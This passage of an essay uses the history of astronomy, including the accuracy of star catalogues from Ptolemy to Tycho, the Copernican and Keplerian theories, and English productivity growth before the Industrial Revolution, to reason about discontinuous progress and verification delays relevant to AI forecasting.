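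Astronomers located the planets by measuring their distances from nearby stars, so errors in a star catalogue carried over into planetary theory, calendars and horoscopes. Catalogues also have an advantage over counts of famous scientists as a measure of progress, because modern astronomers can calculate what the correct entries would have been.

### How to check an old catalogue

The European satellite Hipparcos, launched in 1989, measured about 120,000 stars to roughly a thousandth of an arcsecond (an arcsecond is a sixtieth of an arcminute). Verbunt and van Gent (2010), in *Three editions of the Star Catalogue of Tycho Brahe*, used its results to check Tycho's work in four steps:

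1. They took all the Hipparcos stars that are bright enough to see with the naked eye.
2. They calculated where each star would have appeared in Tycho's time. Stars drift slightly relative to one another, and a slow wobble of the Earth's axis, called precession, shifts the coordinates of all of them together.
3. They matched each catalogue entry to a real star. This was usually the nearest one, unless the brightness or the pattern of neighbouring stars pointed to another.
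4. They subtracted one position from the other and fitted a bell curve to the differences.

The width of the curve (its standard deviation) is the typical error. If errors follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of them are smaller than this. The modern data add almost no error, since calculating back 390 years typically introduces less than an arcsecond. Outliers are a bigger problem because the width of the curve barely reflects them. About 15% of Tycho's entries are wrong by more than 10 arcminutes, probably because someone miscalculated or miscopied them.

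*Astrometric accuracy during the past 2000 years* (Høg 2017) collects results of this kind for the main catalogues. All the observers in the table worked without telescopes.

| Catalogue | Date of observations | Entries | Typical error in arcminutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ptolemy | about 138 | 1,028 | 25 |
| Ulugh Beg, Samarkand | 1437 | 1,018 | 20 |
| Kassel, first catalogue | 1560–1567 | 58 | 2 to 5 |
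| Kassel, second catalogue | about 1586 | 384 | 1.1 to 1.4 |
| Tycho Brahe, Hven | about 1586 | 1,004 | 2 |
| Johannes Hevelius, Danzig | about 1670 | 1,564 | 2 |

### The long reign of Ptolemy's catalogue

Ptolemy may not have measured most of his stars himself. His longitudes are about a degree too small on average, as one would expect if he took positions that Hipparchus had measured some 265 years earlier and added too little for precession. *The star catalogues of Ptolemaios and Ulugh Beg* (Verbunt and van Gent, 2012) cites a statistical analysis that supports this explanation. Its own comparison uses Hipparchus's date, which removes most of the shared error, so the 25 arcminutes mainly reflect the scatter of individual stars around their true positions.

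Medieval astronomers generally updated Ptolemy's catalogue by adding a constant to every longitude, and Copernicus still did this in 1543. Copying introduced new mistakes, so the same star could have quite different positions in different manuscripts. The exception among medieval astronomers was Ulugh Beg, the ruler of Samarkand in Central Asia, whose catalogue of 1437 gave new measurements of nearly all of Ptolemy's stars. He made far fewer gross errors. About 2% of Ptolemy's entries are more than 150 arcminutes out, compared with 0.1% of Ulugh Beg's. But the typical error fell only from 25 to 20 arcminutes.

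So the accuracy of star catalogues did stagnate, but for most of this period hardly anyone tried to improve it. The later advance may have been fast partly because so much easy progress was still left to make.

### The observatories at Kassel and Hven

The first European to try seriously to remeasure the stars was Wilhelm IV, who became Landgrave (ruler) of Hesse-Kassel in 1567. *The star catalogue of Wilhelm IV, Landgraf von Hessen-Kassel* (Schrimpf and Verbunt, 2021) explains that disagreements between editions of Ptolemy's catalogue convinced him that only new observations could save astrology and calendar-making. He founded an observatory at his castle in 1560 and personally measured 58 stars. Sources conflict about how accurate his measurements were. *The Landgrave in Kassel and Tycho Brahe on Hven* (Høg, 2016) gives errors of 10 to 12 arcminutes, but Høg's 2017 figures are 2.2 arcminutes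 in one coordinate and 4.6 in the other. If the later figures are right, most of the improvement had happened by 1567; otherwise, most of it came over the next twenty years.

Tycho spent ten days at Kassel in 1575 and impressed Wilhelm, who urged the Danish king, Frederik II, to support him. The king gave Tycho the island of Hven, where he worked for twenty years with a large staff and built 22 instruments. According to the University of Rostock's *The island Hven*, the king guaranteed him two percent of the royal household's budget for his observatories. *Astrometry during the past 2000 years* (2011) describes the project as the first "big science" in history.

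Wilhelm, for his part, hired the instrument maker Jost Bürgi and the astronomer Christoph Rothmann. For most stars, they began by measuring the altitude as the star crossed the meridian, the north–south line that passes overhead. They used a quadrant, a quarter-circle with a scale marked along its edge. For a star that crosses in the south,

declination = altitude + observer's latitude − 90°

where declination is the star's angular distance north of the celestial equator. The bright star Aldebaran crossed at 54°17′, and they took Kassel's latitude to be 51°19′. This gives a declination of 15°36′, which agrees with the modern value to the arcminute.

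The other coordinate, right ascension, is the sky's equivalent of longitude. To find it, they used a sextant to measure the angle between the star and one whose position they already knew, then solved the resulting triangle. Schrimpf and Verbunt showed that one could start from Aldebaran alone and reach almost every star in the catalogue in a few rounds, using the stars from each round as reference points for the next.

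With this method, any error in the first star's position spreads to all the others. Rothmann and Bürgi placed Aldebaran at 63°10′ instead of 63°4′, probably because they relied on an ancient and much too small estimate of the Sun's distance. All their right ascensions were therefore about 6 arcminutes too large. Tycho noticed the discrepancy and discussed it with them. In a companion paper with the same title, Verbunt and Schrimpf (2021) conclude that the Kassel catalogue is twice as accurate as Tycho's when corrected for this offset, but slightly less accurate when uncorrected. The table gives the corrected figures.

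The improvement came mostly from better instruments and from repeating measurements. Tycho introduced better sights and drew diagonal lines across his scales, which let him read fractions of a division. He also built very large instruments. Bürgi made smaller ones with exceptionally fine metalwork, and a clock accurate enough to time the stars. By the end of 1585, Rothmann found that his repeated measurements agreed to within a third of an arcminute. The average error for eight reference stars was 26 arcseconds at Kassel and 49 at Hven.

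Tycho's full catalogue is worse than this, partly because he wanted to list as many stars as Ptolemy had. He added 227 entries rather late to bring the total to 1,004, and Dennis Rawlins, a modern editor of the catalogue, concluded that Tycho had invented the positions of four of them.

Tycho's observatory and the one at Kassel reached about the same accuracy at the same time, but this is better thought of as one advance in two places than as two independent cases, because the observatories were in close contact. Paul Wittich, who had worked with Tycho, described Tycho's improvements at Kassel in 1584 as though they were his own, which made Tycho furious. From 1585, the two groups exchanged letters about their methods. The timing is therefore weak evidence that the advance was due.

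### Investment as the cause of the jump

Høg defines a jump as a big improvement within a very short time, "the result of great investment of material resources and intellectual efforts". This definition includes the cause, which a purely statistical one would not, and it fits the observatories at Kassel and Hven well. Few private scholars could have paid for a workshop, a staff and decades of observation.

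Money was not enough, though. Ulugh Beg was also a ruler, and he observed for 17 years, but his positions were only 5 arcminutes more accurate than Ptolemy's. Høg says this may be because the astronomers of Samarkand used the equipment and methods Ptolemy had described. If so, the European advance required both a patron and people willing to redesign the instruments.

This matters for how much warning a jump gives. No one could have predicted Tycho's accuracy by extending the trend in earlier catalogues. But a visitor to Kassel in 1575 could have seen a prince spending heavily on measuring star positions and already getting some results. The second Kassel catalogue was finished twelve years later.

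### How many years of progress arrived at once

The discontinuity formula allows a rough estimate of the size of the jump. Between Ptolemy and Ulugh Beg, the typical error fell from 25 to 20 arcminutes in about 1,300 years. It then fell from 20 to 2 in the 149 years to 1586. If errors normally shrink by a constant percentage,

discontinuity = ln(20/2) / [ln(25/20) / 1,300] − 149 ≈ 13,000 years

If they instead shrink by a constant number of arcminutes,

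discontinuity = (20 − 2) / [(25 − 20) / 1,300] − 149 ≈ 4,500 years

The exponential version is more sensible because a straight line would eventually take the error below zero. Both results are far above AI Impacts' threshold for a large discontinuity.

But these estimates depend heavily on how accuracy is measured and on a small difference between two old catalogues. One could just as reasonably measure accuracy by the reciprocal of the error, so that halving the error doubles the accuracy. A straight line through that measure gives about 58,000 years. If Ulugh Beg's typical error had been 22 arcminutes instead of 20, the exponential estimate would rise from 13,000 years to about 24,000. In 2008, Høg put the error of both catalogues at one degree, because he counted the systematic errors in their longitudes. On those figures, accuracy did not improve from one catalogue to the other, and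 the formula has no finite answer.

More seriously, Ulugh Beg's catalogue was not part of the European trend. Europeans did not know of it until a new edition appeared in 1665, long after Tycho had died. Wilhelm and Tycho were improving on Ptolemy, whose accuracy no one in Europe had surpassed. The past rate of progress in Europe was therefore zero, so the size of the discontinuity is undefined. The 13,000-year figure comes from treating Ulugh Beg's Central Asian catalogue and a later European one as part of the same trend.

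None of this casts much doubt on the jump itself. Any plausible extrapolation from the earlier record puts the error in 1586 at around 20 or 25 arcminutes. Instead, Europeans went from 25 arcminutes to 2 within about a generation of starting to measure star positions again.

### A plateau, then four centuries of improvement

After this jump, star positions stopped improving for more than a century. Robert van Gent, in comments that Høg published, suggested plotting the errors as a flat line at Ptolemy's level until the late sixteenth century, a lower flat line at Tycho's level until about 1725, and a downward slope after that. The second Kassel catalogue remained in manuscript until 1666 and had little influence. Tycho's catalogue, which circulated from 1598, became the standard, and Johannes Kepler used Tycho's observations of the planets to work out their orbits.

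Hevelius's catalogue supports the idea of a plateau. It appeared in 1690, after the usual end of the Scientific Revolution, and *The Star Catalogue of Hevelius* (Verbunt and van Gent 2010) found that its typical error was 2 arcminutes, the same as in Tycho's. Hevelius included about 50% more stars and made fewer gross mistakes. Telescopes took decades to improve on the best naked-eye measurements. Hevelius still used naked-eye sights, although telescopes had existed for most of the century, and when the astronomer Edmond Halley visited him in 1679, he confirmed that Hevelius's measurements were more accurate than those from contemporary instruments with telescopic sights.

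John Flamsteed used telescopic sights and pendulum clocks to reduce the error to about 40 arcseconds in his catalogue, published in 1725. By the 1790s, Jérôme Lalande had reached about 4 arcseconds. Over the four centuries after Tycho, observers on the ground improved accuracy roughly a thousandfold, or about 5.5 times per century. The error shrank by about 1.7% per year over this period, compared with about 1.7% per century between Ptolemy and Ulugh Beg. So there was a change of rate as well as a jump, but on van Gent's account the change of rate began more than a hundred years after the jump.

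Satellites then produced two more jumps. Høg (2024), in *Astrometric Accuracy of Positions*, criticises a popular diagram that runs a single smooth curve through all the catalogues from Hipparchus to the present, which he calls "unhistorical and misleading". The first satellite, Hipparcos, was about 100 times as accurate as the best ground-based catalogue, and its successor, Gaia, has improved on Hipparcos by a factor of more than 60 for its 17 million brightest stars. Observatoire de Paris' *Gaia DR4* (2026) announced a further catalogue on 2 December 2026, based on 66 months of observations.

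Hipparcos's hundredfold gain was much larger than the tenfold gain between Ulugh Beg and Tycho. But it equals only about 270 years of progress at the pace of the four centuries before it, while Tycho's equals 13,000 years at the pace before him. Almost all of that difference comes from how slowly astronomy had progressed before Tycho.

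## Planetary theory from Copernicus to Newton

Tycho's observations eventually led to a much better theory of the planets, but the theory's central idea was very old. Aristarchus of Samos proposed in the third century BC that the Earth travels around the Sun, and Copernicus revived the idea in 1543. It did not produce clearly better predictions until 1627, and no one measured the apparent shift in the stars that it implied until 1838. This delay matters for AI because people who expect AI to transform science quickly often assume that a good idea will be easy to recognise.

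### Why the Sun-centred theory predicted no better at first

Seen from the Earth, Mars usually drifts eastward against the stars, but roughly every two years it stops, moves backwards for a couple of months and then resumes its eastward drift. In Ptolemy's system, each planet moves around a small circle, or epicycle, whose centre travels around a larger circle enclosing the Earth. The planet appears to reverse when it moves backwards on the small circle faster than that circle's centre moves forwards. In Copernicus's system, Mars only seems to go backwards, because the faster Earth is overtaking it.

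These accounts sound very different, but they can give identical predictions. Let p be the arrow from the Sun to a planet and e the arrow from the Sun to the Earth. An observer on the Earth then sees the planet in the direction of

p − e

For Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, Ptolemy's large circle corresponds to the planet's motion around the Sun, and his epicycle corresponds to the Sun's apparent motion around the Earth. If the sizes and speeds match, Ptolemy's and Copernicus's systems predict the same position in the sky every night. Putting the Sun at the centre therefore could not improve the predictions by itself.

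The errors came partly from using circles to model planets that move in ellipses and speed up as they approach the Sun. Ptolemy approximated this motion with the equant, an off-centre point from which the epicycle's centre would appear to move at a constant rate. Copernicus believed that heavenly motions must be truly uniform, so he replaced the equant with small circles that had nearly the same effect. This made his system slightly more complicated than Ptolemy's. Gingerich (1975), in *"Crisis" versus Aesthetic in the Copernican Revolution*, counted 18 circles for the motions in longitude (position along the Sun's yearly path through the stars), compared with Ptolemy's 15. Copernicus also had little new data to correct the old numbers, since hardly any recorded observations survive from the centuries before 1450.

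Copernicus did gain a scale for the whole system. The direction of p − e stays the same if both arrows double in length, so Ptolemy could work out only the ratio between each planet's two circles. For Mars, he gave the epicycle a radius of 39.5 units and the large circle 60. In Copernicus's system, Mars's epicycle is the Earth's orbit, which provides a common unit for every planet's distance. Mars must therefore be 60/39.5, or about 1.52, times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, which agrees with the modern figure to within 1%. Gingerich thinks this fixed relation between the orbits is what attracted Copernicus, who compared earlier systems to a monster assembled from well-drawn limbs that did not belong together.

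### How large the errors were

Astronomers of the time usually found a planet's position using tables or an ephemeris, a list of daily positions already calculated from tables. They rarely calculated it directly from a theory. The Alfonsine Tables of the thirteenth century followed Ptolemy, and the Prutenic Tables of 1551 followed Copernicus. Gingerich compared ephemerides of both kinds with modern calculations of the planets' true positions. The Ptolemaic ones sometimes misplaced Mars by 5 degrees, about ten times the width of the full Moon. The Copernican errors for Mars still reached nearly 5 degrees in 1625.

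Tycho's notebooks allow a more detailed comparison, because between 1564 and 1601 he repeatedly wrote down the predictions of both systems beside his own observations. An essay in the review journal Inference collects 301 of these comparisons of longitude.

| | Comparisons | Ptolemy closer | Copernicus closer | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 73 | 54 | 15 | 4 |
| Moon | 18 | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| Mercury | 32 | 11 | 20 | 1 |
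| Venus | 30 | 19 | 11 | 0 |
| Mars | 59 | 7 | 51 | 1 |
| Jupiter | 43 | 7 | 35 | 1 |
| Saturn | 46 | 16 | 30 | 0 |

Copernicus was closer in 116 of the 148 comparisons for the three outer planets. Ptolemy was closer in 84 of 132 comparisons of the same planets' latitude, their distance north or south of the Sun's path. The counts overstate how much evidence there is, because Tycho often made comparisons a day or two apart, when the errors were nearly the same. More than half of the comparisons for Mars come from just two years. But the counts can also understate Copernicus's advantage. Of the 16 Saturn comparisons in which Ptolemy was closer, 15 date from a few weeks in 1600 and have a margin of 5 arcminutes or less, while Copernicus was often closer by more than 2 degrees.

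The essay concludes that Copernicus's predictions were better on balance, and that historians are wrong to call them hardly an improvement. This seems right for the outer planets, and is consistent with Gingerich's result, which concerns the largest errors. On 10 August 1593, for instance, the Ptolemaic prediction put Mars more than 5 degrees too far ahead and the Copernican one more than 4 degrees too far back. Neither prediction was good, though an astronomer might reasonably have preferred the Copernican one.

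The essay's further claim, that sixteenth-century astronomers needed no reason other than observation to adopt Copernicus's theory, is harder to accept. Tycho's notebooks did not appear in print until the twentieth century, so most astronomers never saw his comparisons. Tycho himself never accepted that the Earth moves. He proposed that the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles the Earth, which leaves p − e unchanged, so no measurement of the planets' directions could distinguish his system from Copernicus's.

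Gingerich also doubts that astronomers in 1500 sensed that a breakthrough was due. He recomputed the Alfonsine Tables and used them to generate daily planetary positions for three centuries. The results closely matched the leading ephemeris of the early sixteenth century, so its compiler was using plain Ptolemaic theory, without the many added epicycles that had brought the system close to collapse in a popular story Kuhn helped to spread. If Copernicus was responding to a crisis, Gingerich writes, "the crisis had existed since A.D. 150". He allows that some technical problems, such as how to account for precession, may have helped motivate Copernicus. But a forecaster waiting for signs of strain in the old theory would probably have missed this breakthrough.

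### Kepler's guesses and Tycho's data

In *Terence Tao* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked the mathematician Terence Tao to retell Johannes Kepler's story as a guide to how AI might do science. Kepler's first big idea, in the mid-1590s, was wrong. Astronomers knew of six planets, which leaves five gaps between neighbouring orbits, and there are exactly five regular solids, such as the cube and the tetrahedron. Kepler proposed that God had spaced the planets so that one solid fitted into each gap. The cube went between Saturn and Jupiter. A sphere drawn around a cube is √3, or about 1.73, times as wide as one drawn inside it, but Saturn's average distance from the Sun is about 1.83 times Jupiter's. Kepler gave each sphere some thickness because a planet's distance from the Sun varies, and this made the scheme look better than it was.

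Kepler needed Tycho's observations to test his model based on the solids properly. Tycho gave him only a little data at a time, and after Tycho died in 1601, Kepler took the data and fought with the heirs over it. According to Tao, the model was off by about 10%.

Kepler then spent years on the orbit of Mars. One of his models, which still used a circle, disagreed with Tycho's positions by at most about 8 arcminutes. Earlier observations were too crude to reveal an error that small, but Tycho's were several times more accurate, so Kepler rejected the model. He tried an egg-shaped orbit before settling on an ellipse. In 1609, he published two laws:

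- Each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus.
- The line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, so the planet moves faster when it is closer to the Sun.

A third law followed in 1619. If T is the time a planet takes to go around the Sun, in years, and a is its average distance, in units of the Earth's distance, then

T² = a³

Kepler published this in a book that was largely about the musical harmonies of the planets. The Earth's notes were mi, fa, mi, which he connected with misery and famine.

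Patel compares Kepler to a language model at a high "temperature", a setting that makes its output more random. Kepler tried strange mathematical relationships for about twenty years and kept the few that fitted the data. The comparison is useful but gives too little credit to his calculations, which Tao called a work of genius in data analysis. Tao also thinks people celebrate ideas too much relative to data. Without Tycho's extra decimal place of accuracy, Kepler could not have distinguished the ellipse from the alternatives.

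### A law that fitted and then failed

Kepler had only six planets to support his third law, and Tao thinks he was lucky that it was right. He contrasts it with a rule that the German astronomer Johann Bode popularised in the eighteenth century. In its usual form, the rule gives a planet's distance from the Sun as

a = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ

where n is 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth, 2 for Mars and so on. Mercury gets 0.4 alone. The table compares this rule and Kepler's third law with modern values. Ceres, the largest body in the asteroid belt, stands in for the planet that Bode's law required between Mars and Jupiter.

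| | Actual distance | Distance by Bode's law | Actual period (years) | Period by Kepler's third law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.39 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Venus | 0.72 | 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Earth | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.52 | 1.6 | 1.88 | 1.88 |
| Ceres | 2.77 | 2.8 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 5.2 | 11.9 | 11.9 |
| Saturn | 9.54 | 10.0 | 29.5 | 29.5 |
| Uranus | 19.2 | 19.6 | 84 | 84 |
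| Neptune | 30.1 | 38.8 | 165 | 165 |

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, close to where Bode's law put the next planet. In 1801 Ceres was found between Mars and Jupiter, where the law also predicted a planet. After these two successes, many astronomers thought Bode had found a law of nature. But Neptune, discovered in 1846, was much closer to the Sun than the law predicted, and the pattern now looks like a coincidence.

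Kepler was perhaps a little less lucky than Tao suggests. His law has only one number to adjust, the power of a, and fits the first six planets almost exactly. Bode's law has several, treats Mercury as an exception, and is still off by up to 5%. A careful statistician might therefore have trusted Kepler's law more. But no one could have been sure, and a system that generates thousands of candidate laws from small datasets will produce many that resemble Bode's.

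### From better tables to general acceptance

Kepler combined his laws with Tycho's data in the Rudolphine Tables of 1627. According to the University of Cambridge's *Tycho Brahe and Astronomical Tables*, their predictions were generally about thirty times better than those of earlier and competing tables. An error of 5 degrees would shrink to about 10 arcminutes. Like the gain in star positions, this jump followed a very long stagnation. Someone who followed only the accuracy of published tables would have had almost no warning, but a reader of Kepler's 1609 book would have had 18 years' warning. Astronomers did not recognise the improvement at once, even after the tables were published.

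Kepler could not explain why his laws held. Isaac Newton did so in 1687 with a force that weakens with the square of distance. For a circular orbit, the argument is short. A planet at distance r that goes around once in time T accelerates towards the Sun at a rate of

acceleration = 4π²r / T²

Kepler's third law makes T² equal to a constant k times r³. Substituting this gives

acceleration = 4π² / (k r²)

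Newton could test the inverse-square law on the Moon, which is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as an apple on a tree. If the law holds, the Moon should fall towards the Earth with an acceleration of 9.8/60², or about 0.0027 metres per second squared. The acceleration needed to keep the Moon in its orbit, calculated from its distance of 384,000 km and its period of 27.3 days, is also about 0.0027.

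The law explained tides as well as orbits and falling bodies. In another interview, the physicist Michael Nielsen told Patel that he finds it compelling when one set of ideas explains phenomena that had seemed unconnected. But Newton's contemporaries had reasonable objections. Gottfried Leibniz complained that the theory required a force to act across empty space without any mechanism. Tao adds that Newton wrote in Latin and used unfamiliar mathematics, and that his work became widespread only a couple of decades later, after others had explained it more simply.

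Direct evidence that the Earth moves took longer still. In 1610, Galileo saw that Venus has phases like the Moon's, as Copernicus's theory implied. This ruled out Ptolemy's arrangement but not Tycho's. The obvious test was parallax, the yearly shift in a nearby star's apparent position as the Earth moves from one side of its orbit to the other. Ancient critics of Aristarchus had pointed out that no one could see this shift, and that the stars would have to be enormously far away for it to be invisible. The stars are in fact that far away. When Friedrich Wilhelm Bessel measured a parallax in 1838, it was about a third of an arcsecond, some 400 times smaller than the typical error in Tycho's catalogue.

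### Cheap ideas and slow checks

A verification loop is the time and work between proposing an idea and finding out whether it is right. Patel describes the gap between Aristarchus and Bessel as a 2,000-year verification loop. That figure is somewhat misleading, because hardly anyone was trying to settle the question for most of that period, and James Bradley had already found another effect of the Earth's motion on starlight in the 1720s. Counting from Copernicus, the loop lasted 84 years if better predictions were enough, 144 years if astronomers also wanted a physical explanation, and 295 years if they insisted on parallax.

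The length of the loop matters because of how companies train AI. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, and training strengthens whatever produced the ones that pass a check. This works well for code and mathematics, where checks are quick, and some people expect science to follow because experiments can test theories. In an essay on the Nielsen interview, Patel objects that no one knows how to score a big conceptual advance when it first appears. A scorer that rewarded accuracy and simplicity in 1543 would have given Copernicus little credit. Patel and Tao both overstate this by calling Copernicus's theory less accurate than Ptolemy's. Tycho's comparisons contradict that for the outer planets. But the argument requires only that the new theory was not clearly better, which is true.

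Experiments may also fail to settle which theory to keep. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and astronomers found Neptune almost exactly where he said it would be. Mercury strayed too, by 43 arcseconds a century, so astronomers proposed another unseen planet, which they named Vulcan. Vulcan did not exist, and Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity explained Mercury's motion in 1915. Astronomers had used the same reasoning to defend Newton's theory both times, and they had no obvious way to tell in advance that it would succeed for Uranus and fail for Mercury.

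Tao told Patel that AI has made generating ideas almost effortless, and he expects the main constraint to become working out which ones are good. Journals were already reporting large numbers of AI-written submissions. Peer review can reach a consensus on one important paper in a few years, but it cannot do so for a thousand papers a day. Nielsen doubts that a fixed procedure could replace this judgement, because science gets stuck where existing methods do not apply.

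Patel himself suggests that a society of AI scientists would need members who stubbornly pursue different ideas, sometimes for decades, in case one succeeds. AI might make this much easier, since a company can run many copies of a model at once. A modern computer could test thousands of orbit shapes against Tycho's data in an afternoon, but it couldn't have produced the data that quickly. Mars is easiest to observe when it is opposite the Sun in the sky, which happens only about once every 26 months, so Tycho had about nine chances in his twenty years on Hven.

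### Where checks take a day

In mathematics, checking a proof can be very fast. A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program that verifies every step of a proof once someone has translated it into the program's formal language. Translation used to be the slow part. Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, gives the example of the Liquid Tensor Experiment, in which a team of mathematicians started in December 2020 to check a proof suggested by Peter Scholze and finished in July 2022. By the autumn of 2026, AI could do comparable work in days. Armstrong (2026), in *Autoformalization is now very easy*, describes using AI agents to formalise his own 145-page paper in about 36 hours.

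The local smoothing conjecture shows how quickly a proposed answer can now be checked. Christopher Sogge proposed the conjecture in 1991. It concerns how sharply waves can focus, and it implies that the most extreme focusing is always brief, so waves are much less focused at a typical moment than at the worst one. Mathematicians proved it in two dimensions in 2019. As OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) announced, the company's models proved it in every dimension on 18 October 2026, and a formal proof in Lean confirmed the result the next day.

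Without such tools, even a correct proof can remain in doubt for years. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* recounts how Harald Helfgott announced a proof in 2013 that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. The proof grew to more than 500 pages and was not formally verified until November 2026. Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) describes how fast checks also let mathematicians divide a problem into small pieces, solve them separately and put them back together, confident that each piece is correct.

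So the reply to Patel and Tao is that long delays are specific to certain fields and tools, which can change. This is convincing when it comes to whether a proof is correct, but a proof assistant can't show that the theorem is important or that its method will be useful elsewhere. OpenAI described its new manuscripts as "raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them. Copernicus's theory posed a similar problem, since its main value lay in what Kepler and Newton later built on it.

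Some checks in AI research are nearly as fast as those in mathematics. Researchers can find out within minutes or hours whether a program runs, whether a change makes it faster, or whether a small model scores higher on a test with known answers. It takes longer to learn whether an improvement in small models carries over to large ones, because that may require weeks of training and a lot of computing power. AI that proposes and tests ideas automatically should therefore speed up work with quick checks the most.

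Other questions have no quick check. A model with a high test score may not be useful in a real job, and one that behaves well in tests may not do so in untested situations. It is also hard to tell whether an immature approach will eventually beat a refined one. Tao points out that deep learning, the basis of today's AI, was a niche area for a long time. A new paradigm might at first score no better than existing language models, and laboratories that judged it only on benchmarks might abandon it. If someone then supplied a missing piece, as Kepler did for Copernicus, its performance could rise suddenly even though the idea had been public for years.

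## Economic growth before and after the Scientific Revolution

The work of Tycho, Kepler and Newton did very little for farms and workshops in their lifetimes. Many AI forecasts concern the economy, so it matters how long new knowledge takes to affect what people can produce. England may have the best record for studying this delay, because economists can trace its wages and population back to the thirteenth century.

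### Why wages are a poor guide to productivity

Productivity is the amount people can produce with a given quantity of land, labour and capital. Better tools raise it, but so can wider trade, or laws that give farmers more reason to improve their land.

Real wages (wages adjusted for prices) are an unreliable measure of productivity growth in England between 1300 and 1600, because they also depended on the size of the population. They rose a great deal between 1300 and 1450, mainly because the Black Death and later plagues halved the population, which left each survivor with more land to work. From 1450 to 1600 the population recovered, people had to farm poorer land more intensively, and real wages fell again. As Thomas Malthus argued in 1798, prosperity makes a population grow, and on a fixed amount of land that growth makes each person poorer.

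Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, dealt with this by estimating how much a larger population lowers wages. In the simplest version of their model,

wage = (1 − α) × A × (Z / L)^α

where A is productivity, Z is land, L is the number of workers, and α sets how strongly crowding reduces pay. Land is fixed, so taking logarithms and comparing two dates gives

change in ln A = change in ln(wage) + α × change in ln L

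They calculated α by comparing wages and population in the 1340s and the 1360s, assuming that the Black Death was the main cause of both changes. They skipped the 1350s because a 1351 law was meant to hold wages at their old level. The result was 0.70, which means that halving the workforce raises wages by about 62% if productivity stays the same. If wages stay flat for a century while the workforce grows by half, productivity must have risen by about 33%.

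### English productivity from 1250 to 1860

In 1630, English wages and population were both almost exactly where they had been in 1300. The same number of workers earned the same pay on the same land, so productivity cannot have been very different. Later in the seventeenth century, wages rose above what that population would previously have allowed, which suggests that productivity was growing. The full model, which also includes capital and the effect of income on population, gives these estimates:

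| Period | Productivity growth per decade | 95% range | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1250 to 1600 | 0% | −1% to 1% | none |
| 1600 to 1800 | 2% | 1% to 4% | about 350 years |
| 1810 to 1860 | 5% | 3% to 8% | about 142 years |

The doubling time in years is 10 × ln 2 / ln(1 + growth per decade).

The growth rate of productivity changed, but its level did not jump. At 2% a decade, productivity in 1700 would have been only about 22% higher than in 1600. The simplest version of the model puts growth after 1600 at 4% a decade, but temporary fluctuations around the trend were also typically about 4%, so someone living in 1620 could hardly have noticed that growth had begun. The discontinuity formula gives no finite answer here because the past rate was zero, as it was for European star catalogues.

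The starting date is less certain than the table suggests. Bouscasse and colleagues considered every decade from 1550 to 1800 and found 1600 the most likely, but the simplest model gives only a 60% chance that the change came before 1640. They chose 1810 in advance as the break representing the Industrial Revolution, so their results are not evidence that growth sped up at that particular time.

How much productivity growth sped up depends on what one counts as productivity. Before steam power, most energy came from people, draught animals and firewood, which all required land for food or trees. In 1560, coal supplied about 7 of the 65 petajoules of energy that England and Wales used. By 1850, it supplied 1,689 of 1,835. Land became much less of a constraint, and population growth reduced wages less. The 5% figure excludes this change, treating it as a separate shift in the structure of the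 economy. If one assumes that land stayed as important as before, the estimate for the early nineteenth century is 16% a decade, a doubling time of about 47 years. Both choices are reasonable, but the lower figure probably understates how much industrialisation changed the economy.

Gregory Clark, who compiled the wage data, had earlier concluded that English productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, but Bouscasse and colleagues put it 96% higher in 1850 than in 1500. They traced part of the disagreement to an error in Clark's best-known series, which created a false drop of about 22% between the 1540s and the 1550s. Their results changed little when they used other wage series or population estimates. When they allowed for people working more days a year, their estimate of growth after 1600 rose slightly, to 3% and then 6% a decade.

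Workers did not necessarily benefit from rising productivity. Between 1730 and 1800, productivity rose substantially, but rapid population growth caused real wages to fall slightly. Wages did not reflect the progress for another generation or two.

### From science to industry

The new science had barely begun by 1600, when English growth started. Gilbert published *On the Magnet* that year, Galileo had not yet built his telescope, and the *Principia* did not appear until 1687. Bouscasse and colleagues list other possible causes of the growth, including the Reformation, the sale of monastery lands, cheaper books, wider literacy and overseas trade. London grew from 55,000 people in 1520 to 475,000 in 1670, probably because of trade. The timing alone does not show whether science contributed to growth, growing wealth paid for science, or some of these other changes encouraged both.

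Science might still have helped sustain growth later. The economic historian Joel Mokyr argues that knowledge of how the world works and knowledge of how to make things began to improve each other. In *On the Shoulders of Science*, Koschnick (2023) tested this using the titles of works published in Britain between 1600 and 1800. Koschnick used language-processing software to identify works that drew on ideas from another field, such as books on trades that used applied physics, and checked whether those works were more likely to influence others.

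In the early seventeenth century, borrowing between science and the crafts was a disadvantage. Koschnick suggests that early science contained too many false facts, and craftsmen had written down too little of what they knew, for either group to gain much from the other. This disadvantage disappeared over the century. By the end of the eighteenth century, borrowing had become an advantage in a few fields, though it was still mildly harmful in some others.

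Koschnick also studied English patents from 1700 to 1820. Patents whose wording resembled scientific texts tended to be more innovative in industries where one would expect science to help, such as chemical patents that resembled works on chemistry. The same was true of textile patents that resembled works on applied physics, which is more surprising because historians often attribute the textile machines to practical tinkering. Most of that link came from precise measurement and systematic quantification, and less from Newtonian mechanics. So the habits investigators acquired in the seventeenth century may have been more useful to industry than their theories.

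These are associations, and Koschnick says they cannot show how much of the Industrial Revolution was due to science. The historian David Landes called the connection "extremely diffuse" and thought that more knowledge had flowed from technology to science than the other way. If Koschnick's results are right, though, the exchange between science and industry took roughly a century after the *Principia*, and nearly two after Gilbert, to become clearly productive even in a few fields.

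### Hanson's growth modes

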